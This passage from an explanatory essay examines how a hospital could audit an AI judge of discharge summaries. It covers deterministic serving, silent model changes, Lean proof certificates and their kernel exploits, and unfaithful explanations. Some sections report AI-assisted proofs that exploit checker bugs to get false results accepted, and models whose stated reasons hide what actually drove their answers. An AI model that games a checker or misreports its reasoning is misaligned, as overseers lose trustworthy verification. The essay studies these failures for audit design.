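In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested both modes by comparing a model's raw scores for possible next tokens bit by bit. Among other things, they varied the batch, the size of the pieces in which the server reads a long prompt, and the reuse of stored calculations from earlier requests. On Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four configurations matched in every comparison. On Gemma 3 4B, all four produced mismatches under every kind of variation, and vLLM matched in none of 90 comparisons when the server split the prompt differently. Gemma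 3 is not on vLLM's list of tested models, and a small mismatch in scores need not change any word of the answer. Still, the hospital's judge sends the same system prompt and rubric with every summary, so its server is likely to reuse stored calculations.

Qin and colleagues also built their own serving program, with a computer-checked proof that these variations leave the scores unchanged. Its results matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. Their definition of determinism assumes a fixed model and deployment, and Zhao and colleagues exclude changes of hardware, software version or number format from their guarantee. To repeat a run exactly, an auditor therefore needs the type of GPU and the serving software that the vendor used on day seven, so the record has to name both.

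Determinism also slows text generation. Zhao and colleagues found that one generation step for a batch of 32 requests took 19.4 milliseconds with standard routines, 88.4 with batch-invariant ones, and 32.6 with their own system. Their system keeps most of the fast standard routines by processing each prompt alone and then padding every batch to one fixed size. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that with batch-invariant serving, one customer's demand for determinism can slow down everyone in the same batch, and that this cut total output by 56% in one test. The paper suggests that this may be why people use deterministic serving mainly for debugging and verification. A hospital that checks a few hundred summaries a day on its own machine would hardly notice the delay.

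Vendors that sell access to models over the internet promise less. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* warns that determinism is not guaranteed. It marks as deprecated both the seed setting and the "system fingerprint", a code that helps users notice changes in the systems that run a model. Cohere cautions that updates to a model may invalidate a seed. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the version of its interface dated 21 October 2026 rejects any request that sets a temperature. The apixaban record lists a temperature of 0.2 and the seed 4411, but an auditor using one of these services might be unable to apply them.

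### Models that change or disappear

A re-run also requires the same model, and vendors can change a model without telling anyone. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 model services from 10 providers for more than four months. Every hour they sent each service the letter "x", asked for one token in reply, and recorded the log probabilities that the service reported for the most likely tokens. Because these values fluctuate even when nothing has changed, they averaged each token's value over 24 samples and again over the next 24, then took the mean absolute difference between the two sets of averages. They flagged a change only when this difference was large in absolute terms and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent mean.

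Researchers found 37 suspected changes across 29 services. Of these, 34 affected models with downloadable weights, where customers might expect the most stability. Nobody outside the providers knows for certain what happened. Two companies declined to share details, though one of them, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly. The detection method cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware. It also works only on services that report log probabilities, which 23% of the reachable services on one large marketplace did. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that needs only the returned text and was used to monitor 131 services.

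Chauvin and colleagues put the cost of hourly monitoring of this kind at $0.14 a year for a model at GPT-4.1's prices. If the hospital had run such a monitor since day seven and seen no change, a matching re-run in month three would be stronger evidence. If it had flagged a change in week five, the hospital would know that a different verdict might come from a different system.

Some product names are meant to change their contents. On 7 October 2026 OpenAI pointed the name "chat-latest" at a newer model.

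Customers cannot re-run a check once the provider has retired the model. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model, and requests to the model fail after the retirement date. It announced on 30 September 2026 that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5, and did so on 30 November. A hospital that had used this model to certify a summary in early September would have had no notice of the retirement at the time. It could no longer repeat the check on Anthropic's own platforms by early December, when the patient's daughter asked her question. OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice for its generally available models but may retire preview versions with as little as two weeks' notice. Its August 2025 version of GPT-5 is due to shut down on 11 December 2026.

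Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its retired models, and OpenAI says some developers may be able to buy dedicated capacity after a model is shut down. A hospital that wants to be sure it can re-run the judge could require that in its contract. It could also choose a judge with downloadable weights and keep a copy of the weights and the software that ran them.

### Reproducing a whole rubric

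A judge that is very consistent on single items can still be inconsistent on a whole document. If each of 20 rubric items reproduces with probability 0.98, independently of the others, the probability that all 20 reproduce is

0.98^20 ≈ 0.67.

With 20 items, about one re-run in three would differ from the original on at least one item. The apixaban summary contained 31 statements, which lowers the chance of a re-run matching on all of them to about 53%. To reproduce all 20 items 95% of the time, each item would need about a 99.7% chance of being reproduced.

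Treating the items as independent is a simplification, because a different token early in the answer can change several later labels at once. Differences therefore tend to cluster, which makes a complete match more likely. If the 20 items, each with a 2% chance of changing, always changed together, a complete match would occur 98% of the time. The chance of a complete match can't fall below 60%, however the changes are related, because the chance that at least one item changes is at most 20 times 2%, or 40%.

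Whether a changed label affects the certificate depends on the threshold. The hospital requires 31 supported statements out of 31, so a single changed label turns a pass into a fail, whereas under a 90% threshold the summary would still pass after a few changes. Under the hospital's rule, a summary that failed on five statements could pass only if all five labels changed. An auditor who re-runs a week's work under that rule should therefore expect passes to change more easily than fails, and should compare the individual labels as well as the final results.

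### Stable verdicts with unstable reasons

*The Stability Trap* (Shergadwala, 2026) measured how often judges repeat their verdicts and how often they repeat their reasons. Shergadwala works at Workday, which sells human resources software, and built two test applications from that field. One turned feedback about an employee into a performance review, and the other turned a worker's history and goals into a "career vision statement".

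Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, Llama 3.1 405B and a small DeepSeek model with 8 billion parameters each wrote one text for each of 80 invented employees. All four models then judged all 320 texts, including their own. Each judge answered a list of yes/no questions about each text and justified each answer. Some questions were objective, such as whether the text had at most 200 words, and others were subjective, such as whether its tone was constructive. Every judge assessed every text 90 times at temperature 0, which gave 115,200 assessments.

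*Verdict stability* is the percentage of runs in which a judge gives the same answer to the same question about the same text. *Reasoning stability* takes more steps. Software first extracts the core of each justification: a number for counting questions, a quoted phrase for questions about specific content, or the main wording with filler words removed. A second model converts these extracts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and a clustering program groups extracts whose lists are nearly identical. The score is then

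reasoning stability = (runs in the largest group ÷ all runs) × 100.

If a judge answers "yes, the text is short enough" in all 90 runs, but its most common count of the text's words, 185, appears in only 17 of them, verdict stability is 100% and reasoning stability is 19%.

The experiment produced similar figures. Average verdict stability ranged from 99.3% to 99.99% across combinations of application and question type, while reasoning stability varied widely by question.

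| Question for the judge | Application | Reasoning stability |
|---|---|---|
| Does the review have at most 200 words? | Performance review | 19% |
| Is the statement within its word limit? | Career vision | 30% |
| Is the vision action-oriented? | Career vision | 35% |
| Does the feedback encourage improvement? | Performance review | 40% |
| Is the tone constructive? | Performance review | 71% |
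| Is the headline a punchy slogan? | Career vision | 83% |
| Does the text name at least two of the listed skills? | Career vision | 92% |
| Does the text give at least two project examples? | Performance review | 96% |

Scores on subjective questions ranged from 35% to 83%. Questions that asked the judge to find particular items in the text, such as skills or projects, scored above 90%, apparently because there were only a few possible passages to cite. Questions about word counts lack this constraint, because a language model reads text as tokens and has no built-in way to count words.

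The high verdict stability is less impressive than it looks, because a judge that answered "yes" to everything would score 100%, and most of the texts seem to have passed most of the questions. On one question the judges' answers agreed across runs 99.8% of the time, but Fleiss' kappa, a statistic that discounts agreement expected by chance, was only 0.52. Shergadwala treats the low kappa as a known artefact of lopsided data and prefers a different statistic, which gave 0.996. Both numbers are correct, but the experiment contained few failing texts, so it barely tested whether verdicts on such texts are stable. The small DeepSeek model was also less consistent than the averages suggest, and its agreement fell to 88.6% on a question that combined several conditions.

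The reasoning scores depend on the number of runs. With five runs, the largest group always contains at least 20% of them. The word-count question in the performance review scored 33% with five runs and 19% over all 90. Scores from studies with different numbers of runs are therefore hard to compare.

Shergadwala attributes the instability to the judges' inability to answer a question consistently, since temperature 0 removes random sampling. But batching can also change an answer at temperature 0, and the experiment did not separate the two causes. Repeating the experiment in full would be difficult because Anthropic retired both versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from its own platforms in October 2025, three months before the paper appeared.

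### When differently worded reasons count as different

A reasoning score may be low partly because the same reason was worded differently. Shergadwala chose a very strict similarity threshold because the clustering program had to keep the numbers 155 and 156 apart, and then applied the same threshold to prose. The program could put "the tone is supportive throughout" and "the review uses encouraging language" in different groups, though most readers would consider them the same reason. The 35% for action-oriented visions is thus probably lower than a human reader would estimate, but the 19% for word counts reflects real disagreement about a number.

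For an audit, the reasons given across runs should point to the same evidence and apply the same rule. If two runs report word counts of 185 and 192 for the same text, at least one is wrong. If a judge calls a vision action-oriented because of the word "transform" in one run and "lead" in another, both reasons can be true. The difference still matters to someone who wants to challenge the verdict, because refuting one reason does not refute the other.

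Two explanations can also be worded similarly but differ in meaning. "Apixaban 5 mg matches the admission order" and "Apixaban 5 mg matches the latest order" differ by one word, but the second is false if a newer order exists. Software that compares overall meaning might well group them together. The hospital could avoid this by making the judge return, in a separate field, the identifier of the chart entry behind each label. Two runs would then count as giving the same reason if the identifiers and labels matched, however the judge phrased its explanation. The judge could still give the same reason in every run without that reason having produced the verdict.

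### Leaving countable checks to code

Shergadwala recommends that auditors use ordinary code for whatever code can check, such as word limits, file formats and exact phrases, and keep LLM judges for questions of meaning and style. The concern is that a judge's invented numbers make the audit trail misleading, and nobody thinks to check them when the verdict is the same every time.

The experiment supports this advice only in part, because it measured stability, not accuracy. If a text has 120 words, a judge that counts 115 in one run and 131 in the next is still right that it is under 200. Near the limit, a wrong count can change the verdict. Even without the experiment, there is a case for using code, because a word counter gives the same result every time, costs almost nothing to run, and has its exact rule written in the code, including whether "follow-up" counts as one word or two.

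Many checks on a discharge summary are of this kind. The hospital's order system stores drug, dose and time in separate fields, so a program can find the latest apixaban order and compare its dose with the one in the summary. A language model may still have to extract the dose from the summary's prose, but finding the latest order and comparing the doses need no judgement. In the apixaban case, the program would have caught the error if it had read the live order system, but it would have approved 5 mg on every run if it had used the same outdated index as the judge.

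### Proving which model produced the output

Re-running a judge shows what the model does now. Showing that the claimed weights produced the claimed output on day seven requires other methods, all of which the vendor or the hospital must set up in advance.

The commitments and zero-knowledge proofs that Kroll and colleagues suggested for decision rules can also cover a language model. The model's weights serve as the committed rule, and each verdict gets its own proof. Systems that produce these proofs usually work with whole numbers, so engineers first have to convert the model's floating-point arithmetic. The conversion removes the batching problem, because whole-number addition gives the same result in any order. But the proof then covers the converted model, so the hospital's verdicts have to come from that version.

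The main obstacle is the time needed to produce proofs. In December 2025, Chauvin and colleagues reported that zkLLM, a system from 2024, needs several minutes to produce a proof of about 200 kilobytes for a model with 13 billion parameters. They considered this far too much overhead for busy servers. A hospital has lower volumes. At ten minutes per proof and one proof per verdict, 100 summaries would take about 17 hours on one machine. That is conceivable for a small judge, but many judges have far more than 13 billion parameters.

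Some processors, including recent Nvidia GPUs for data centres, can sign a statement about the software they are running, using a secret key that the manufacturer places inside the chip. This is called attestation. When the judge starts, the hardware hashes the software, the software can hash the model's weights, and the hardware signs the hashes. The hospital checks the signature with the manufacturer's public key and compares the hashes with the expected values. If the software also signs each verdict with a key tied to that statement, the hospital can link the verdict to the weights. The model runs almost as usual, so attestation needs far less computation than a cryptographic proof. But the hospital has to trust the manufacturer and assume that nobody with physical access to the machine has extracted the key.

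An auditor can also run statistical spot checks on a sample of outputs. TOPLOC, a 2025 method that Chauvin and colleagues describe, uses locality-sensitive hashing, which, unlike SHA-256, gives similar values for similar data. An auditor who repeats a computation can therefore tolerate small rounding differences and still notice a different model. TOPLOC takes much less computation than a zero-knowledge proof but needs the provider's cooperation. With deterministic serving, the auditor can demand an exact match instead, but responses are slower. In Zhao and colleagues' 2026 test, each step took about 68% more time with their system and more than four times as much with batch-invariant routines.

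*API-TAIL* (2026) tests whether a provider secretly sends some requests to a cheaper model. The test uses only the returned text, so it doesn't need the provider's cooperation. Legitimate differences in settings tend to shift all responses slightly, whereas substitution leaves a few responses that look very unlikely for the advertised model.

Spot checks are better for detecting a repeated practice than for ruling out a problem with one verdict. If a vendor substitutes a cheaper model in 5% of calls, and the auditor can recognise every substitution, a random sample of 60 calls has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95^60) of including at least one. If the vendor substituted the model for only one call in 1,000, the one for the apixaban summary, a random sample of 60 of those calls would have a 6% chance of including it.

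None of these methods can show that a verdict was correct. Qin and colleagues note that a system can meet their definition of determinism and still give outputs that differ from those the model should produce. A zero-knowledge proof rules out that kind of computational fault, but the model can still be wrong about the patient. In the apixaban case, a valid proof would show that judge 3.2 received 14 chart entries and returned "pass", and that the vendor had not swapped the model, but the dose would still be wrong. The hospital could extend the attestation to its selection software, but the signed evidence would only show that the software had searched its index correctly, and the index was out of date.

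## Certificates that anyone can check

An auditor who can't reproduce a verdict, or who distrusts the verifier behind it, can still accept the result if it comes with evidence that is easy to check. Formal proofs are among the few AI outputs that allow this today, and their remaining problems show how much of the idea could work for a discharge summary.

### Results that come with their own evidence

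Suppose a program reports that 8,633 is not a prime number. If it also returns the factors 89 and 97, anyone can confirm the answer by multiplying them on paper, without studying the program or running it again. Computer scientists call a program that returns such evidence with every answer a *certifying algorithm*. For an input *x*, it returns an answer *y* and a piece of evidence *w*, the witness. A separate checker reads all three and accepts only if *w* shows that *y* is the right answer for *x*. If the checker is correct, every answer it accepts is right, even if the algorithm has bugs.

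Checking an answer can take far less work than finding it. In 1876 the mathematician Édouard Lucas showed that 2^67 − 1, a number with 21 digits, is not prime, but his method gave no factors, so anyone who doubted the result had to repeat a long calculation. In 1903 Frank Nelson Cole presented the factors 193,707,721 and 761,838,257,287. Anyone could then confirm the result with one multiplication, without knowing how Cole had found the factors.

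The answer "prime" needs a different witness, since a prime has no factors to show. For a prime *p*, the witness can be a number *g* and the prime factors of *p* − 1. The checker confirms that *g*^(*p*−1) leaves remainder 1 when divided by *p*, and that *g*^((*p*−1)/*q*) does not, for any prime factor *q* of *p* − 1. For *p* = 11 and *g* = 2, the prime factors of *p* − 1 = 10 are 2 and 5. When divided by 11, 2^10 = 1,024 leaves remainder 1, 2^5 = 32 leaves 10, and 2^2 = 4 leaves 4, so 11 is prime. This convinces only someone who accepts the theorem that connects these remainders with primality. Every checker depends on some reasoning of this kind, which somebody has to get right once.

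### Statement, proof term, kernel and axioms

Lean extends the idea to any claim that people can state in its formal language. The claim about 8,633 looks like this:

`theorem not_prime : ∃ a b : Nat, 1 < a ∧ 1 < b ∧ a * b = 8633 := ⟨89, 97, by decide⟩`

The part before `:=` is the statement that there are natural numbers *a* and *b*, both greater than 1, whose product is 8,633. The part after it is the proof, which gives the factors and uses `decide` for the arithmetic. `decide` is one of Lean's tactics, which are programs that fill in parts of a proof. Lean turns the proof into a *proof term*, a formal expression with no steps left out.

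In Lean's logic, every statement is a type, and a proof of it is a term of that type, much as 5 is a term of the type "natural number". The kernel checks a proof by computing the proof term's type and comparing it with the statement. If a faulty tactic builds a wrong term, the comparison fails.

A proof may also use axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. Three are standard. They state, roughly, that equivalent propositions are equal, that related elements become equal when grouped into classes, and that one can pick an element from any non-empty type. An auditor has to read the list of axioms a theorem uses, because an author can declare the desired theorem as an axiom and then "prove" it in one line. Any name other than the standard three needs attention. `sorryAx` means that somebody left a gap. `Lean.trustCompiler` means that part of the calculation ran as compiled code outside the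 kernel, and the Lean Language Reference warns that external checkers cannot check such proofs.

### Why nobody has to explain the AI

In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), its model Claude wrote 13 million lines in 11 days and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems. Reading the proof at one line per second, without sleeping, would take five months. People can accept it without reading it because Lean's kernel has checked every step.

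Four days later OpenAI announced that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that 10,000 AI agents found the result, running on a model that the public cannot use. Jacobs's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest problems* reports that the search took 88 hours and produced a formal proof in Lean. No outsider can repeat that search. But the Lean Kernel Arena, a website that tests proof checkers, includes a 1.5-gigabyte test named "navier-stokes-euler", which is presumably this proof or part of it. Lean's official checker finishes the test in about 11 minutes of processor time.

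An outsider can audit a Lean proof with only the statement, the proof and a working checker. The audit does not depend on whether the model that wrote the proof still exists, what it was trained on, or whether its account of its own reasoning is true.

Mathematicians often want more than a valid proof. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen discusses an OpenAI proof that starts where one of Yuen's papers left off. Yuen writes that checking the calculations might take an afternoon, but wouldn't explain why the approach made sense or what else it could prove. Such an explanation helps people who want to build on the theorem, but isn't necessary for someone who only needs to know whether it holds.

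### What a reader still has to trust

A reader who accepts a Lean proof relies on the kernel, the software around it, the axioms, and the match between the formal statement and the informal claim. How much each of these matters depends on who wrote the proof. The Lean Language Reference distinguishes honest proofs, whose authors may make mistakes, from malicious ones, which exploit bugs or mislead the reader. It classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. This makes sense even without ill intent, because a system that searches for anything the checker will accept can find a flaw in the checker as easily as a proof.

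Readers can usually check an honest Lean proof by looking for two blue check marks beside the theorem in the editor and reading the list of axioms. A malicious proof can pass both checks, because Lean files can run their own code while Lean builds them. That code could tamper with other files on the computer, or redefine a familiar symbol so that a trivial statement looks like a famous one.

The surrounding software can also fail without any fault in the kernel. *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, has a screenshot of Lean's blue check marks beside a short, nonsensical proof of the theorem, which Claude had needed 13 million lines to prove. The flaw was in a low-level function that cuts pieces out of text, and it affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1. Trail of Bits found it while trying out a code review method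 with GPT-5.6.

### How Comparator checks a proof

For proofs that may be malicious, the Lean developers recommend a tool called Comparator, which they first built for a mathematics competition between AI systems. The person who wants a proof writes a Challenge file with the theorem's statement and leaves the proof open. The other party supplies a Solution file with the same theorem and a proof. A settings file lists the axioms the proof may use. As Lean's *Comparator* documentation describes it, the tool then works in six steps:

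1. It builds the Challenge file in a sandbox, a closed-off environment where code can write to almost nothing outside the project's build folder.
2. It exports the result to a plain data format, again in a sandbox. Comparator avoids loading Lean's compiled files directly, because a skilled attacker could hide an exploit in one.
3. It builds and exports the Solution file in the same way.
4. It compares every definition that the theorem's statement depends on, and requires each to be identical in both files.
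5. It confirms that the proof uses only the permitted axioms.
6. It replays everything in the Solution file through Lean's kernel. Users can also switch on nanoda, an independent kernel written in the programming language Rust.

Comparing the definitions stops an author from redefining "prime" or "<" to prove something easier. The export prevents any code in the proof from interfering with the final check.

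The result holds only if the Challenge file and everything it imports are trustworthy, the sandbox works, and the kernel is correct. The user must also not have compiled the Solution file earlier, since it could have rewritten the Challenge file then. With nanoda switched on, only one of the two kernels needs to be correct.

Comparator is weaker when the solver has to supply a definition as well as a proof. Suppose the challenge is to determine whether the Riemann hypothesis is true. The solver is supposed to define the answer as "true" or "false" and prove that the hypothesis is equivalent to that answer. But a solver can instead define the answer as "the Riemann hypothesis" and prove that the hypothesis is equivalent to itself. This passes every check without establishing whether the hypothesis is true. The documentation therefore requires an additional verifier, possibly a person, for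 all challenges of this kind.

### The false disproof of July 2026

In July 2026, an AI-assisted proof compromised soundness. Two months earlier, Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026) had described a system in which AI provers verify cryptographic software, and had written that AI output "cannot compromise soundness" because the Lean kernel checks every proof.

The proof concerned the Collatz conjecture, which says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" that left no gaps. Lean's kernel and a copy of nanoda both accepted it, and the list of axioms was empty.

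On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a short proof of `False`, a statement that has no valid proof and implies every other statement. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after Gopinathan's report. These details come from a postmortem by Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, quoted in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

The flaw was in how the kernel handled nested inductive types. An inductive type is a kind of data defined by listing the ways to build it. A list, for example, is either empty or an item followed by another list. An inductive type is nested when it refers to itself inside another type, as when a tree consists of a label and a list of smaller trees. The kernel handles a nested type by generating and checking an auxiliary type, which in this example is in effect a version of "list" that holds only trees.

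The outer type can also take a parameter that none of its building rules mentions. Such a parameter disappears from the auxiliary type, so the kernel never checked the expression supplied for it. The Collatz file supplied a meaningless expression that read a field from a value of the wrong type. It hid this expression behind a hash collision, in which two different expressions have the same hash. Lean's internal hashes are short, so collisions are much easier to produce than with SHA-256. The file derived `False` from the unchecked expression, and then derived the negation of the Collatz conjecture from `False`.

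An honest author was unlikely to trigger the flaw by accident, because Lean checks the parameter when it processes an ordinary source file. The exploit had to use a program that sends its definitions straight to the kernel. But the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) confirms that Comparator offered no protection, since Comparator's last step uses the same kernel.

Nanoda did check the neglected parameter, but it had an unrelated bug. It did not verify the name of the type from which an expression reads a field. Jeremy Chen had already reported that bug, and nanoda's developers had fixed it about a week before Gopinathan's report. The file got past nanoda only because the copy was a week old and lacked the fix. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report.

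A second checker adds less protection than simple arithmetic suggests. If each of two checkers wrongly accepts one invalid proof in 10,000, and their errors are independent, both will accept one in 100 million. That calculation assumes invalid proofs arrive at random, but someone who searches for an invalid proof that both checkers accept needs only one to exist. The Collatz exploit combined two bugs to make one. The errors also aren't always independent. Lean4lean, another checker, had the same flaw as the official kernel because its developers had ported that part of the code. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* page warns that for this reason lean4lean is not really an independent implementation.

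### More flaws, found with AI

The Collatz exploit was one of several that summer. Six days before Gopinathan's report, Lean's developers had fixed a different kernel flaw, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), that flaw did not affect people who used Comparator. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), published on 10 August, lists further fixes, including one for another flaw that did affect Comparator users.

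The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) describes a new round of problems eleven days later. One flaw let an invalid proof through both the official kernel and nanoda. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI found another using the company's internal models. An OpenAI agent then wrote two different exploits for it, and nanoda rejected both. Two more problems were in software that the kernel relies on. On a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, a counter in Lean's runtime could overflow and corrupt the kernel's data, making it possible to build a proof of `False`. Old versions of GMP, the library that Lean uses for arithmetic with very large numbers, could also give wrong results in rare cases.

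De Moura commented, "This is going to keep happening" (quoted by Brossard, 2026, in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*). Proof assistants have always had such bugs. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a blog post on the Collatz incident, mentions soundness bugs in Isabelle, another proof assistant, and many others. AI can now find these bugs more quickly, but developers can also run the same models on their own kernels before anyone else does. Klaus and colleagues' sentence is still a fair description of the design, but only for a kernel without exploitable flaws, and Lean's kernel had such flaws in July and August 2026.

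### Checking old proofs again

A flaw in a verifier casts doubt on everything it has approved. Brossard's advisory gives the example of the Common Criteria, an international standard for certifying security products, which requires formal proofs at its highest level. Any Lean proofs used for such a certification would be in doubt until someone ran them through a repaired kernel. Brossard advised organisations that use Lean for security to re-check their stored proofs. The advisory also stated that no stable release contained the fix, although version 4.32.2 had come out five days earlier.

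The Lean project does not appear to have announced a single re-check of all existing libraries. The Lean Kernel Arena comes close to this for Mathlib, the large library of mathematics on which most Lean proofs build. By late November 2026, the repaired official kernel, version 4.35.0, had accepted all of Mathlib in about 34 minutes of processor time. More than twenty other checkers had also accepted it, the fastest in about a minute, though several of these are variants of one another. Updating a library to a new version of Lean also means recompiling it, so the new kernel checks its proofs. Outsiders cannot tell whether companies have re-checked their private proofs.

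The Arena's developers also turned the exploit into a permanent test. The page for Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "nested-unused-param"* shows that version 4.28.0 of the official kernel, an old release, still accepts the invalid proof, while the current kernel and nanoda reject it. Anyone can see these results and the file that was tested.

Few other kinds of verifier let an owner recheck past approvals this way. Suppose the hospital's vendor admitted in month three that judge 3.2 often overlooks changed doses. The hospital would have to find every summary the judge had passed and send it to another judge, which may have faults of its own, or to clinicians, who need time and may disagree. A fault in the checker doesn't damage stored proofs, so the owner can replace the checker, run the new one overnight, and get a list of any past approvals that no longer hold.

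This requires keeping the evidence in a usable form. Lean's compiled files generally work only with the version that produced them. Proofs exported to the plain data format are safer, since every checker in the Arena reads it. In that format, all of Mathlib takes up 5.9 gigabytes. The record should also name each checker and its version. After 28 July, organisations with that information could find the approvals that relied on an affected kernel, while those that had recorded only "verified in Lean" had to re-check everything.

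### When the theorem is not the claim

Re-checking a proof cannot reveal that people proved the wrong thing. The difference between a formal statement and the claim people care about is often called the specification gap, and it occurs even in very careful work.

Lean-zip is a file compression program written in Lean, with a proof that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original. A researcher who tested it found two bugs, both outside the part that the proofs cover. One was a denial-of-service flaw, which lets an attacker halt the program, in behaviour that nobody had specified. The other was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that compiled Lean programs rely on. It was a heap overflow, in which a program writes past the end of the memory reserved for it. Nobody found an error in the proved code, but a user who took "verified" to mean "safe to run on any file" would have been wrong.

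Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes proofs that Claude wrote, in a project with the company Theorem, about the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Because the proofs are about compiled code, they also cover faults that the compiler introduces. The guarantees are limited to 239 test programs that feed data into the libraries, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). For any input below 64 megabytes, each program ends normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check.

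Before these proofs, developers tested the libraries by fuzzing, which means running the same programs on huge numbers of random inputs and looking for crashes. The proofs cover every input below the size limit, which no amount of fuzzing can do. They don't cover functions that the test programs never call, inputs over the limit (such as a 65-megabyte file), or wrong answers that don't cause a crash. They also assume that the real computer behaves like the researchers' model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. A good certificate would name the test programs, the size limit and the model of the machine, instead of stating only that "Claude verified this library."

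OpenAI has published proofs with a file that lists each formal statement, the axioms it uses and its review status. This helps readers avoid confusing a computer's check of the proof with a person's check that the statement means what its title suggests.

The expert committee on quantum Yang–Mills theory spent most of its effort checking what the formal statements meant. On 3 November 2026, Douglas and colleagues reported that they were checking whether the definitions and problem statements matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and whether the formal proof agreed with the version written for human readers. This work led to their stronger tests. A kernel could not have done it, because it has no access to what physicists mean by "Yang–Mills theory".

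The committee also judged attribution, which has no formal statement. In their report of 25 November, Douglas and colleagues found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work its construction relies on. A paper can mislead readers about who did what even if its proof is valid and its theorem correctly stated.

The committee withheld OpenAI's proof files during its review, which drew criticism, and outsiders could not run a checker on the files until the committee released them. It still thinks a short, fixed delay is useful, so that a proof can appear with an account of what it establishes. But it concluded that a group should not set the policy it applies, and on 25 November it released all the remaining material. Each item carries the label "unassessed" and a note of any problems the committee already knows about. Readers can now check the proofs themselves, but for those items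 they must also compare each theorem with its announcement, which is normally the committee's work.

### Which parts of a discharge summary could carry evidence

The hospital required that the summary contain nothing the patient's chart does not support. Nobody knows how to write that requirement completely in a formal language. A program would need a definition of "support" that works for free text, and the definition would have to determine, for example, whether a nurse's note of "kidneys a bit worse today" supports "the patient developed acute kidney injury". The VeriFact study found that clinicians disagree about such cases, so a formal definition would have to settle questions that have no settled answer in medicine. Most requirements on AI outputs are similarly hard to formalize, including that an essay be original, that a legal summary be fair, or that advice be safe.

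Some parts of the summary are different. The drafting system could attach evidence to each of them, and a short program could check it.

| Part of the summary | Evidence attached | What a program can check | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug and dose | The latest order, with proof that no later one exists | Drug, dose and frequency match | Whether the dose suits the patient |
| Laboratory result | Identifier of the result | Value, unit and time match | Whether a more important result is missing |
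| Dates of stay | Entry in the admissions system | Dates match | Whether staff entered them correctly |
| Quotation from a note | Identifier of the note and position in it | The words are identical | Whether a later note corrected them |
| "She recovered well" | None | Nothing | The whole statement |

The drug entry needs the most care because the chart did contain an order for 5 mg, so the evidence has to show that no later order replaced it. The Merkle tree from the hospital's log can be adapted for this. The order system sorts the patient's medication orders by drug and then by time, builds the tree, and signs the root together with the time of day. To show that an order is the latest for its drug, the drafting system supplies that order and the next one in the list, with hashes proving that both belong to the tree and are adjacent. If the next order is for another drug, no later order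 for the first drug can exist in that list. An order at the end of the list needs a marker after it to show that the list stops there.

In the apixaban case, the draft would have cited the admission order for 5 mg. The next order in the sorted list was the day-four order for 2.5 mg of the same drug, so the check would have failed. The program must also reject an old root. A tree built on day three would have contained only the admission order and "proved" that 5 mg was current, which is the error the hospital's outdated search index caused. The program could require the root to be no more than a few minutes old when the hospital issues the certificate.

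A pharmacist, the family doctor or the daughter's lawyer could repeat this check without access to the judge or its vendor. But they would have to trust the order system to sort and record every order. If a doctor had halved the dose by telephone and nobody had entered the order, the evidence would still be valid even though the summary was wrong.

The certificate should then claim no more than the evidence shows: "Every drug and dose in this summary matched the latest order in the hospital's system at 10:42 on day seven." The family doctor would learn less from this than from the original wording but could rely on it without trusting an AI model. The hospital still needs a judge or a clinician to check the rest of the summary, such as why the doctor changed the dose or how well the patient recovered. For those parts, an auditor can examine only the reasons the judge or clinician gives.

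## Whether the reasons a verifier gives are its real reasons

A rationale can be *plausible*, meaning that it convinces readers, without faithfully reporting what produced the verdict. *C²-Faith* (Mittal and Arike, 2026) credits this distinction to a 2020 paper by Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg.

Suppose the hospital's judge passes the summary of a man who is going home after pneumonia, and gives the reason that his antibiotic matches the latest order. A pharmacist checks the chart and confirms that it does. The summary also carries the header "Reviewed by consultant". An engineer then changes the antibiotic to a wrong one and runs the judge again. It still returns "pass" and gives the same reason, but returns "fail" when the engineer removes the header. The original reason was true and convincing, but the header produced the verdict. A faithful explanation would have been that the header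 names a consultant, which no clinician would have accepted as grounds for passing the summary.

Running the unchanged summary again would not have exposed the problem, however stable the judge's reasons were.

### Hints that models use without mentioning them

In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues planted misleading hints in test questions, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The hints changed the models' answers, but the models' step-by-step explanations did not mention them. In 2025 Yanda Chen and others at Anthropic tried six kinds of hint on reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before answering. When a hint had changed the answer, the written reasoning acknowledged it 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

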